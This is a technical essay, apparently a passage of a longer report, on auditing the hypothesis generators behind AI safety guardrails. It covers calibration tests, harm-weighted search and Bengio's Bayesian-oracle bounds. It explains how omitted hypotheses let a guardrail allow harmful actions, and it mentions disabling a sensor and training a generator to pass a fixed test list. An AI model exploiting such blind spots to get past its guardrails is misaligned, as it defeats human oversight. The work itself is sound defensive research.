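Differences in how hard hypotheses are to find distort this capture-recapture estimate, as they do error seeding. Almost any sampler can easily find short theories that are close to many others, but isolated ones are hard to find. In the table, which covers 100 hypotheses, each sampler independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

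| | Total | Generator finds | Reference finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 45 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 | 41 | 41 |

The samplers have found 59 hypotheses between them and missed 41. But the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, which makes the search look almost finished, with only 2 hypotheses left to find.

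Separate estimates for the easy and hard hypotheses would each give the correct 50. But the auditor would have to know which hypotheses are hard, and an expected overlap of half a hypothesis is too small for a usable estimate. Hypotheses that neither sampler can reach don't affect the calculation. The estimate can be too high if the two samplers specialize in different regions, but shared difficulty seems more likely, so auditors should treat the result as a lower limit. A second learned generator would be less useful for this check than a reference sampler, because similar training tends to produce similar gaps.

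### If the reference is weaker than the generator

People train generators partly because ordinary samplers struggle with many separated modes. In a 2021 grid experiment, Bengio and colleagues made the modes harder to reach by lowering the score of the cells between them from 0.1 to 0.001. The Markov chain then took much longer to visit every mode, while the GFlowNet slowed only slightly.

The difference was larger for small drug molecules, in a space of up to 10¹⁶ states. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 modes with a predicted score above 8, where each distinct molecular framework counts as a mode. MARS, an MCMC method known to work well on molecules, found fewer than 100. If a reference this weak finds nothing that the generator lacks, the check might seem to have tested very little.

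An independent sampler that finds only some of the hypotheses may still test the generator well, depending on which ones it finds. If the generator omits 10% of the hypotheses it should cover and the sampler finds 100 of them at random, the sampler will fail to find any of the omitted ones only about once in 38,000 tests. A bias toward easy hypotheses is a more serious weakness. Finding 100 easy hypotheses provides almost no evidence about whether the generator covers the hard ones, and finding more easy ones doesn't help.

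A sampler that does worse on average can also do better on particular problems. In the earlier experiment with a chain of 100 states and a high score at each end, an ordinary GFlowNet needed about 190,000 paths to find the far end. A Metropolis sampler that starts at the same end and proposes a step left or right with equal probability would reach it in about 29,700 steps on average. Picking states at random would take about 100 tries. The Metropolis sampler does well because it continues from its current state, whereas the GFlowNet starts every path from the beginning. On causal graphs, a Metropolis sampler can also remove arrows, so it can approach a graph from more complicated ones, while a GFlowNet that only adds arrows can't.

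The reference sampler can also run for longer. A generator has to work quickly on every new data set, but an auditor can spend days on a few. Meel and colleagues similarly justify testing samplers against an ideal one because the ideal sampler is usually too slow for everyday use but can be used to certify a faster one. The molecule comparison gave both methods similar budgets, so it doesn't show what MARS would have found with a hundred times as many steps.

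Running the reference sampler longer helps least with theories like the earlier one about five separate faults, because a sampler that makes small changes gets as little guidance from partial versions of the theory as the generator does. Tempering lowers the barriers around such a theory, but it also reduces the theory's advantage over the enormous number of poor ones, so a tempered chain may run for a very long time without finding it.

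## The case for testing calibration on simulated data

An auditor using a reference sampler can notice a missing hypothesis only if the sampler finds it. With simulated data, the auditor already knows one hypothesis that deserves consideration, because it produced the data. Counting how often the generator recovers planted hypotheses also relies on knowing the true hypothesis, but it works poorly when the posterior is spread so thinly that proposals rarely repeat. Calibration tests avoid this problem by comparing a numerical property of the hypotheses, such as their length or the harm they predict. The auditor checks where the true hypothesis's value falls among the values for the generator's proposals.

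### Ranking the true hypothesis

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced the standard test. For a generator of causal graphs, it could work like this:

1. Draw a graph from the prior.
2. Simulate data from it.
3. Give the generator the data and draw 19 proposals.
4. Count the arrows in the true graph and in each proposal.
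5. Record the true graph's rank, which is the number of proposals with fewer arrows. If some proposals tie with the true graph, place it at random among them.

The auditor repeats this with, say, 1,000 graphs and plots how often each rank from 0 to 19 occurs. If the generator samples from the posterior, all 20 ranks are equally likely.

This is because a planted hypothesis drawn from the prior has the same distribution, given its data, as a draw from the posterior. Drawing a hypothesis and then data produces each pair as often as drawing the data first and then a hypothesis from the posterior. The planted hypothesis and a faithful generator's 19 proposals are therefore 20 draws from the same distribution, so the planted one has a 1 in 20 chance of landing in each position when we sort them. The same holds if we sort by any other number we can compute from a hypothesis, which is called a test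 quantity.

The shape of the plot is a clue to the fault. If the proposals vary too much, the true hypothesis tends to rank near the middle and the plot has a hump. If they vary too little, it often ranks near one end or the other and the plot is U-shaped. A generator that avoids complicated graphs proposes too few arrows, so the true graphs cluster at the high ranks.

The auditor can't choose which hypotheses to test. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single true value. If an auditor simulated data only from complicated graphs, even a faithful generator would fail the test, because its proposals would rightly include simpler graphs.

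### A generator that ignores the data

Suppose a generator ignores the data and draws hypotheses from the prior. The true hypothesis also came from the prior, so the ranks are uniform for length, predicted harm and every other quantity that depends only on the hypothesis. But the generator will almost never propose a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million, even if the data raise its posterior to 50%.

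In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed that this problem, widely believed to be an inherent limit of the method, comes from the choice of test quantity. They also showed that adding the likelihood of the data as a test quantity fixes it, because the true hypothesis produced the data and so usually fits them better than a random draw from the prior does.

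For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal priors, and we toss it ten times. A generator that ignores the tosses proposes each possibility half the time. If we rank the true possibility among 19 proposals by probability of heads, the generator passes the calibration test. But the true possibility has the higher likelihood in 97% of simulations. If we rank by likelihood, its average rank is therefore about 14, instead of the 9.5 expected from a calibrated generator.

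Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two unknown means. When the sampler ignored all the data, checking the likelihood revealed the fault after a handful of simulations. When it ignored one of three data points, about 20 simulations were enough. When it ignored one of 20, the signal was still weak after 1,000 simulations, although checking the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. So if a hazard appears in only one of many records, an auditor may need to test the likelihood of that record separately.

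### What 1,000 simulations can miss

Even with a good test quantity, a calibration test can easily miss an omission. Suppose a generator is faithful except that it never proposes one hypothesis, which has a prior of 1%. This hypothesis predicts more harm than any other, and the auditor ranks by predicted harm and groups the ranks into 20 bins.

In 99% of simulations, some other hypothesis is true and the ranks are uniform. In the other 1%, the omitted hypothesis is true and outranks every proposal, so its rank goes into the last bin. In 1,000 simulations, this sends about 10 ranks to that bin. One in 20 of them would have landed there anyway, so the excess is about 9.5.

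| Simulations | Expected in the last bin if faithful | Standard deviation | Excess due to the omission | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 95 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 69 | 950 | 13.8 |

With 1,000 simulations, the last bin would hold about 60 ranks. A faithful generator would have at least one bin that full in roughly 80% of audits, so the count wouldn't raise suspicion. The fault is obvious with 100,000 simulations.

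Audits of the usual size are at the weak end of this table. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bin, or 400 for 20 bins. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, gives 1,000 to 10,000 simulations as the typical requirement for reliable results.

Wide bins are part of the problem. If the auditor draws 999 proposals per simulation, there are 1,000 possible ranks, and a faithful generator should put the true hypothesis last about once in 1,000 simulations. The faulty generator would do so about 11 times. Chance alone would produce 11 or more about once in 100 million audits, so 1,000 simulations are enough to detect the fault after all. This only works if the omitted hypothesis has an extreme value of the chosen quantity. If its predicted harm is average, its ranks scatter across the middle and are much harder to spot.

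### Expected coverage

Another common test uses credible sets. A 90% credible set is the smallest set of hypotheses to which the generator gives 90% of its probability. The expected coverage is the share of many simulations in which this set contains the true hypothesis. It should be 90%, and if it is lower, the generator is overconfident.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, found that every algorithm they benchmarked could be overconfident, including three families of neural methods. Combining several trained networks reduced this overconfidence. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which revisits this work, notes that other kinds of generative model came into use later, so the 2021 results don't directly apply to them. It also argues that underconfidence does much less harm than overconfidence, which seems right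 for a guardrail that has to notice hazards.

Omissions make a generator overconfident by a predictable amount. If a generator omits 5% of the posterior mass and samples the rest correctly, its 90% sets contain the truth 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% of the time. With 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 0.9 percentage points, so the 4.5-point gap is clear. An average omission of 1% would lower coverage by only 0.9 points, about one standard deviation.

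The auditor can compute expected coverage by ranking the true hypothesis by the generator's probability of proposing it, so expected coverage is also a rank test. It is useful for finding omissions because every omitted hypothesis has a probability near zero and ranks at the bottom, whatever it predicts. The auditor therefore doesn't have to guess which kind of hypothesis is missing.

However, expected coverage is an average over data sets, so credible sets that are too wide for some can offset ones that are too narrow for others. A generator that always returns the prior also has perfect expected coverage, because the true hypothesis is drawn from the prior and so falls in the generator's 90% set 90% of the time.

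### Tests with random reference points

In *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) introduced Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), a coverage test that needs only the generator's proposals, not their probabilities. For each simulation, the auditor picks a reference point and calculates the share of proposals that are closer to it than the true hypothesis is. If the generator is faithful, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For causal graphs, the reference point could be another graph, and the distance could be the number of arrows that differ.

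Lemos and colleagues describe TARP as sufficient to prove that inference is accurate. Their theorem requires four conditions:

- Coverage is correct at every level, not just at 90% or 95%.
- It is correct for every possible rule for choosing the reference point from the data.
- The generator gives positive probability density wherever the posterior does.
- Both densities are continuous.

The third condition assumes that there is no complete omission, so the theorem can't be used to show this. The fourth excludes discrete theories such as graphs and formulas. An actual test also uses one or a few rules and a finite number of simulations. TARP may still detect an omission, and a clear failure is evidence of a fault even when the language is discrete, but passing the test doesn't prove that a theory generator is correct.

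The choice of reference point matters for the same reason as the choice of test quantity. Lemos and colleagues ran 500 simulations with an estimator that returned the prior. Its coverage was correct when they chose the reference points without looking at the data. The fault appeared when they instead set each reference point to the first observation plus a random number. An auditor of causal graphs could similarly run a quick search on the data and use the resulting graph as the reference point.

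### Calibration on the data at hand

All these tests average over simulated data sets, but a guardrail has to be right about the particular data set it is used on. Suppose a hazard has a posterior of 9% for half of all data sets and 1% for the other half, and a generator proposes it 5% of the time for both. The generator passes any rank test based on predicted harm, because the hazard is true in 5% of simulations overall. But it underestimates the hazard's probability by almost half for the data sets where the hazard is most likely. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) likewise calls calibration tests necessary but not sufficient, because errors for different observations can cancel.

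In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose centering the test on the real data. The auditor draws a "true" hypothesis from the generator's proposals for the real data and simulates more data from it. The generator then receives the real and simulated data together, and the auditor ranks that hypothesis among the new proposals. This works because a posterior can serve as the prior for the next batch of data.

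The results can differ greatly from those of the averaged test. Säilynoja and colleagues trained neural networks to infer the parameters of two models of human decision-making. Both networks passed the averaged test, but on two real data sets, one was badly miscalibrated for the average time people take to process what they see. For a model of hare and lynx populations, the averaged test showed a possible problem that was absent for the historical data. The extra test takes only seconds for a trained network, so there is little reason to skip it.

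However, this test can miss omitted hypotheses. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that biased inference is very unlikely to remain consistent as more data arrive. This is plausible for many sampling errors, but a consistent omission is an exception. If a generator never proposes hypothesis D and is otherwise faithful, its proposals follow the exact posterior for a prior that excludes D, and that posterior updates consistently. The test never draws D as the truth, so the ranks are uniform. The averaged test at least draws D with its prior probability.

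*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (Picchini, 2026) addresses a related weakness. A test centered on an approximate posterior rarely samples regions where the approximation gives too little probability. Picchini therefore draws the true values from a widened version of that posterior, for example one with standard deviations 25% larger. If the test fails with the narrower version but passes with the wider one, the failure still counts, because averaging over a wider region can hide a small faulty one.

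Widening helps with hypotheses just outside the region the generator favors, but it probably does little for separate modes. Picchini's implementation removes components with negligible weight from the approximation before widening it, so it would not test a mode that the approximation has almost lost. Picchini also fits a new approximation for each width and cautions that the results for wider versions are not direct evidence about the original posterior.

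Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, instead train a classifier to tell whether a simulated data set is paired with its true hypothesis or with one of the generator's proposals. If the generator is faithful, no classifier can beat chance on any data set. The auditor then applies the trained classifier to proposals for the real data.

If the generator omits D, which has a posterior probability of 5%, its other proposals are each slightly too common, and an ideal classifier would give them only a 51% probability of being generated, instead of 50%. But if the auditor gave the classifier D, it would assign that pair a probability of 0. So the auditor should also give the classifier hypotheses from other sources, such as a reference sampler. Training a classifier this accurate may take a lot of data, and *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) warns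 that local tests may need too many simulations to be feasible in realistic cases.

A simpler option keeps the averaged test but uses only simulations that resemble the real data. Modrák and colleagues consider this practical when the auditor cares about one kind of data set, but not for checking many kinds separately. It is suited to detecting omissions because the true hypotheses still come from the prior, not from the generator. If D has a prior of 1% but a posterior of 5% for data like these, it will be true in about 50 of 1,000 selected simulations, compared with about 10 of 1,000 unselected ones. Ranked by predicted harm, those 50 would nearly double the count in the last of 20 bins, an excess of almost seven standard deviations.

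The number of simulations needed depends on how closely they have to match the real data. If one in 1,000 is close enough, the auditor needs a million simulations to get 1,000 matches, although the generator only has to run on the matches. Detailed real data may have no close matches, and loosening the criterion brings back the problem of averaging.

### Choosing quantities for discrete theories

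When theories are discrete, ties make the ranks uneven even if the generator is faithful, so the original form of the test fails. Modrák and colleagues solve this by breaking ties at random, which lets an auditor use counts and even yes-or-no features, such as whether a graph has an arrow from A to B.

Testing each arrow separately is not enough, because the earlier generator that proposes either both of two arrows or neither gets each arrow's frequency right and would pass. Modrák and colleagues found the same pattern for a sampler that got each of two parameters right but not their correlation. In their example, the likelihood was the first quantity to reveal the fault, but it might not help here because all four combinations of the two arrows may fit the data equally well. Counting how many of the two arrows are present would reveal the fault. The true graph has exactly one of them half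 the time, while the proposals have none or two, so the ranks cluster in the middle.

Modrák and colleagues prove that a sampler is correct if and only if it passes the test for the correct posterior probability divided by the sampler's own probability. They call this ratio impractical, partly because it requires the correct posterior. That is less of an obstacle for a theory generator, because ranks depend only on order and an auditor can get the same ranks by using the unnormalized score in place of the posterior.

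The auditor can use estimates of the generator's probabilities instead of exact values. If the auditor estimates them the same way for the true hypothesis and the proposals, noise makes the test less sensitive but doesn't cause a faithful generator to fail.

| Test quantity | Omissions it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length or number of arrows | Long or complicated hypotheses | Misses omissions unrelated to length |
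| Predicted harm | Unusually alarming hypotheses | Weak if the omitted hypothesis predicts average harm |
| Likelihood of the data | Hypotheses that fit unusually well | Misses omitted hypotheses that fit about as well as the rest |
| Generator's own probability | Anything it almost never proposes | A generator that returns the prior passes |
| Score divided by that probability | Any omission, given enough simulations | Requires the generator's probabilities |

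An auditor should choose a few of these quantities before looking at the results. With ten independent quantities, each tested at the 1% level, a faithful generator would fail at least one test in almost 10% of audits.

The test must also let the theory vary. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes a system that selects a model and estimates its parameters. Its calibration test uses 200 simulated data sets but keeps the model fixed and ranks only the parameters. The parameter estimates for a damped oscillator were approximately calibrated, with slightly low coverage, but this result doesn't show whether the system omits models. To test that, an auditor would have to draw the model from the prior as well and rank it on a quantity that differs between models.

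## The case for auditing the hypotheses that would change a decision

A calibration test can need 100,000 simulations to detect one missing hypothesis, and most of that work concerns hypotheses whose absence would hardly matter. A guardrail only has to decide whether to block an action, and many omissions would not change that decision. An auditor who knows what the decision is can look first for the omissions that would reverse it.

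### How far an omission moves a risk estimate

Let *m* be the omitted mass. Let *x* be the average probability of harm under the omitted hypotheses and *r* the average under the remaining ones, both weighted by posterior. The correct estimate is *m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × *r*. After renormalizing, the system reports *r*. Subtracting gives

error = *m* × (*x* − *r*)

In the example with hypotheses A to D, omitting D gives *m* = 0.05, *x* = 0.90 and *r* ≈ 0.014. The error is 0.05 × 0.886, or 4.4 percentage points, the gap between 5.8% with D and 1.4% without it. If the omitted hypotheses predict as much harm as the rest, the error is zero however much mass is missing.

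Since *x* and *r* both lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed *m*. So if an audit shows that the omitted mass is below 1%, the risk estimate is at most one percentage point too low. That is useful for a guardrail with a threshold of 3%. But if the guardrail has to block any action with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the true risk could be 100 times the threshold despite the same audit result. If harms differ in size, an auditor can replace the probabilities with expected losses, such as deaths. The formula still holds, but the limit on the error becomes *m* times the largest possible difference in loss, which may be enormous.

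### Searching in proportion to harm

The remedy is to sample hypotheses in proportion to their posterior times the probability of harm they predict. D contributes 0.045 of the total risk of 0.058, so sampling this way would draw D 78% of the time instead of 5%. A reference sampler only needs to multiply each hypothesis's unnormalized score by the probability of harm it predicts, which raises D's score from a twelfth of A's to 7.5 times A's.

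When the search finds a candidate, the auditor can work out whether it would reverse the decision without knowing the sum of all the scores. Let *T* be the total score of the hypotheses already on the list, *S* the candidate's score, *h* the harm it predicts and *t* the threshold. Adding the candidate pushes the estimate above the threshold if

*S* × (*h* − *t*) > *T* × (*t* − *r*)

A, B and C score 60, 25 and 10, so *T* is 95. A candidate that predicts harm with probability 0.90 reverses the decision if it scores more than about 1.8, and D scores 5, which is enough. If the reported estimate had been 2.9% instead of 1.4%, a score of 0.11 would have been enough. The auditor can reasonably start with decisions near the threshold, because smaller omissions can reverse them. But a generator that omits hypotheses predicting harm produces low estimates, so its most dangerous mistakes may be far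 from the threshold. The auditor should therefore also check a random sample of the actions that looked safest.

An audit should report missed harm as well as missed mass. Missed harm is the share of the correct risk estimate that comes from omitted hypotheses.

| Omitted hypothesis | Missed mass | Missed harm | Reported estimate | Decision at a 3% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 13% | Block |
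| B | 25% | 9% | 7.1% | Block |
| C | 10% | 3% | 6.2% | Block |
| D | 5% | 78% | 1.4% | Allow |

The reported estimate equals the correct one times (1 − missed harm) / (1 − missed mass), so it is never less than the correct estimate times (1 − missed harm). If missed harm is below 10%, the system reports at least 90% of the correct estimate, whether the risk is 5% or one in a million. This solves the problem with small tolerated risks, provided the auditor can measure missed harm.

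On real data, that would take a complete list. On simulated data, an auditor can estimate missed harm by planting hypotheses in proportion to prior times harm, rather than the prior alone. Among simulated data sets that give A to D the posteriors above, D would be the planted hypothesis 78% of the time, so a generator that omits D would miss the planted hypothesis that often. A faithful generator would almost never miss it, given enough draws.

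### Loss-calibrated inference

Statisticians have studied a similar idea for building approximations. In *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (2011), Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani start from the standard result in decision theory that someone who can compute the exact posterior can do so without considering the decision, then use it for any decision. They argue that this no longer holds when the posterior is approximate, because an approximation can be good overall but bad where the decision depends on it.

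They measure quality by the extra expected loss from acting on the approximation. Suppose harm carries a loss of 1 and blocking an action carries a loss of 0.03, which is what a 3% threshold implies. The right decision in the example is to block, with a loss of 0.03. Without D, the guardrail allows the action, with an expected loss of 0.058, so the extra loss is 0.028. Omitting A, B or C causes no extra loss, because the guardrail still blocks.

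Lacoste-Julien and colleagues illustrate this with a nuclear plant whose temperature is uncertain. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical temperature, and the operator can shut the plant down at moderate cost or keep it running and risk a meltdown. One standard method of fitting a bell curve fits the large peak and misses the small one. Another matches the overall mean and spread, but underestimates the chance of overheating so much that the operator keeps the plant running. A curve fitted with this decision in mind leads the operator to shut it down.

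That curve doesn't fit the posterior well in other respects, and infinitely many other curves would lead to the same decision. An audit tied to one decision has the same limitation. A theory generator could pass an audit for the "run or shut down" decision and still omit hypotheses that matter for deciding which pipe to replace.

An auditor should use the measure rather than the 2011 algorithm. The algorithm fits its approximation to the posterior multiplied by the utility of the current action, so it gives less weight to states where that action ends badly. An auditor looking for danger needs to give those states more weight. Still, the algorithm improved on a standard method in small classification experiments, especially when one kind of mistake was penalized more heavily than the other. Later work, including *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) and *Loss-calibrated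 expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022), builds losses into other approximation methods.

### Acting on the worst plausible theory

A guardrail could also reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause major harm, instead of averaging over hypotheses. Bengio proposes this in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024). If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones and predicts such harm, the guardrail will reject the action. In practice, it would look for a hypothesis whose posterior times predicted harm exceeds a threshold by sampling hypotheses on the assumption that harm occurs, which is the harm-weighted search described above.

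Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn this into a theorem. Their stronger rule has three steps:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts.

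Suppose we accept a probability δ that the guarantee fails. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the figure from step 3, however much data arrives and whatever action we consider. The data points don't have to be independent.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. This lower bound exceeds α, so the true theory then always passes step 2, and the maximum in step 3 is at least as high as the harm the true theory predicts. The proof assumes that the set of theories is countable and includes the true one with a positive prior, and that the posteriors are exact.

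One missing theory can lead the guardrail to allow a harmful action. Suppose hypotheses A to D each have a prior of 25% and δ is 10%, so that α must be below 0.025, say 0.02. D has 5% of the combined posterior, so it passes step 2, and the cautious estimate is 90%. Without D, the cautious estimate is 2%, and a guardrail with a 3% threshold allows the action. Omitting D cuts the average by a factor of about four, from 5.8% to 1.4%, but it cuts the cautious estimate by a factor of 45. The guarantee still holds if A, B or C is true, but if D is true, the guardrail has allowed an action with a 90% chance of causing harm.

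More data may not reveal that the true theory is missing. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. Such a theory can predict routine observations almost perfectly and still be wrong about a rare accident.

Caution also limits how much reward an agent can collect. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an artificial task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories, one for each setting of ten hidden yes-or-no values. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With α close to 1, deaths were frequent. At middling values, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over the theories. For δ = 10%,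 the guarantee requires α below about 0.0001, which is at the strict end. The experiment used the complete set of theories, so it did not test the effect of omitting any.

In his post, Bengio calls missing modes "the really serious danger", because a spurious hypothesis only makes the system too cautious and training can correct slightly wrong probabilities. The harm-weighted search would use the same network, so it would have the same gaps. When Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner changed the target to emphasize a candidate's worst scores, the correct distribution put 2 to 10 times as much probability on candidates that met every requirement. But their replay results showed that a better target doesn't help a sampler that only revisits what it has already found. An auditor should therefore run the harm-weighted search with a separate algorithm.

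Bengio also suggests giving the system every theory that people have written down, so that it could miss only theories that humans also miss. That would be a large improvement for known hazards. But the trained network must still propose those theories when they fit the data, and an auditor can test whether it does.

### Diagnoses that must not be missed

Medicine already has tests of this kind. A differential diagnosis lists conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Physicians call some of these conditions "cannot-miss" because overlooking them could be disastrous, so they belong on the list even when they are improbable.

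Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview only the triage information from 20 teaching cases and counted how many of the cannot-miss diagnoses it proposed. Three physicians had verified the list of these diagnoses for each case. Two cases had none, which left 18. The model proposed a median of 92% of the diagnoses per case, not significantly more than GPT-4 or physicians did, but in about a quarter of the cases it proposed 62% or fewer. The same model had a perfect score in 78 of 80 assessments on a general scale for the quality of written reasoning, so that scale gave almost no sign of the missed diagnoses.

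Other studies also find that a list can be incomplete even when the final answer is right. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, failure rates were lowest for the final diagnosis and highest for the differential diagnosis, where they often exceeded 80%. The study counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, so the figure doesn't show how often a dangerous condition was missing. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) more directly assessed the recognition of acute, life-threatening conditions and found shortcomings in about 10% of the applicable cases. In one fever case, eight of the ten models failed to diagnose scrub typhus, a rare infection.

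*High sensitivity for peripartum cardiomyopathy among large language models during differential diagnosis* (Gausepohl, Ricke-Hoch and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a single disease, a form of heart failure that occurs around childbirth and affects roughly one in 1,000 to 1,500 births in Germany. The researchers described a 34-year-old woman with each of the seven possible combinations of breathlessness, swelling and palpitations, with and without mentioning that she had given birth two weeks earlier. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the disease every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash always listed it when the prompt mentioned the birth, but missed it in several of the other prompts, mostly those that included palpitations. Varying the clue is a good design, because a generator may propose a dangerous hypothesis only when the data make it obvious. But the researchers ran each prompt only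 once, so we can't tell whether Gemini never proposes the disease in those cases or proposes it half the time.

The results also depend on what the test counts. van Zanten, Boel and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope*, compared GPT-4o with 18 medical professionals on referral letters for patients who had fainted. GPT-4o's lists included the final diagnosis in 75.9% of 54 cases, compared with 48.6% for physicians. Yet in the four dangerous cases, those with a cardiac cause, GPT-4o's first diagnosis was wrong three times. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the check covered only the first diagnosis, although GPT-4o often included a cardiac cause in the rest of its list.

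Van Zanten and colleagues also used a precision score that gives one point for including the right diagnosis and subtracts a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A list of five that includes the right diagnosis scores zero, the same as an empty list. GPT-4o averaged −6.9% on this score and physicians 22.9%. The penalty is reasonable for a tool that gives its list straight to a busy doctor, but it is wrong for a theory generator with an honest scorer, because the scorer can discard the wrong answers.

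The closest equivalent to measuring missed harm is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which tests recommendations about what to do for a patient, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The benchmark is based on 100 real requests for specialist advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, and the scoring weights errors by the severity of the potential harm. Depending on the AI system, the recommendations could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. In a randomized study of 101 physicians, those who used AI often left out appropriate actions even though it had suggested them.

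*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm caused by bad advice. Across six models, average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while the score for bad advice never exceeded 0.61. GPT-5.2 had the lowest reported score for bad advice, 0.09, but scored 1.13 for omissions. A benchmark that scored only bad advice would have made it seem much safer than it was.

Serious gaps can be rare in ordinary use. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers of an AI assistant in African primary care judged its differential reasoning strong in 83% of responses, incomplete in 15%, and seriously deficient or misleading in 1.6% (24 responses). One of those 24 failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. That failure would barely change an average over all the responses.

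### If the weights are wrong

A harm-weighted audit needs a model of harm, and that model may be wrong about the same hypotheses the generator misses. Suppose it wrongly gives D a 1% probability of harm instead of 90%. D's share of the harm-weighted search then falls from 78% to 3.7%. An ordinary search would give D 5%, so the weighting has made the omission harder to find. A guardrail that used the same model would allow the action even if D were on the list.

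This concern is practical because language models increasingly judge harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a jury of them to replace the physicians who annotate benchmarks like Wu and colleagues', on the grounds that physician annotation doesn't scale. Opus produced the scores in *IatroBench*, and it was also one of the six models tested and had the lowest omission score. It may have deserved that score, but a model that doesn't recognize a danger could both leave it out of its answers and fail to penalize the omission.

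Bengio and colleagues describe a more basic version of the problem, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records harm. The two make identical predictions while the records are accurate, so the data can't favor either, and a cautious system should keep both. A model of harm trained on the records may learn only the second. It would then not flag an action that disables the sensor as harmful, and a search weighted by that model would pass over theories that predict harm from the action. Bengio proposes treating the meaning of harm as uncertain and considering every plausible interpretation, but a generator can omit interpretations too.

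The other objection is that focusing on known harms leaves unlisted ones untested. Physicians can write a list of cannot-miss diagnoses because earlier patients died of them. Developers can also train a generator on a published list until it passes, without improving its coverage of anything else. This objection is strong against fixed lists but weaker against a harm-weighted search, which can find a theory nobody has written down, as long as the harm model covers what the theory predicts.

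Auditors can limit both problems by splitting the search, drawing half the hypotheses in proportion to posterior times harm and half in proportion to the posterior alone. The combined search then draws D about 41% of the time if the harm model is right about D, and 4.4% of the time if it is wrong. Either way, it draws every hypothesis at least half as often as an ordinary search would. The auditor still needs a second judge of harm, one that didn't learn from the same data, to recognize that a theory found this way is dangerous.

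## Does rediscovering a known law show search or memory?

Established scientific laws are useful test cases because the right answer is known. An auditor can supply measurements of gravitational force, for example, and check whether the generator proposes Newton's law. But the generator may have learned the law in training, just as it may have learned a published list of dangers. A language model trained on textbooks may recognize the problem and write down the law without searching the alternatives.

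Researchers disagree about how much rediscovering a known law shows about a theory generator. Some regard it as recall from memory, which is no evidence that the generator can produce hypotheses nobody has written down. Others reply that scientists also start from what they know, so a test that makes prior knowledge useless measures the wrong thing.

### How memory inflates a recovery rate

Suppose a generator has memorized a share *m* of the test laws and always proposes those, while its search finds a share *s* of the others. Its measured recovery rate is

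*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*

With 100 known laws, *m* = 60% and *s* = 30%, the generator recalls 60 laws and finds 12 of the other 40 by search, so it scores 72%. On equally difficult undiscovered laws it would score 30%, so its miss rate would be 70% rather than the 28% measured in the test.

The error carries over to estimates of how many hypotheses the generator has missed on real data, because the auditor estimates the total by dividing the number found by the recovery rate. If the generator has found 30 hypotheses, the auditor would estimate a total of about 42 instead of 100.

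An auditor can estimate *m* by running the test without data, as HypoBench did, and then solve for *s*. This estimate of *m* is probably too low, because a model that can't produce a law from a description alone may still recognize it after seeing a few measurements.

### Rewriting familiar equations

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) designed *LLM-SRBench*, a benchmark of 239 problems of two kinds, to make recitation harder. They had seen a small language model's error on 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures drop suddenly within the first few attempts, which looks more like recall than gradual search.

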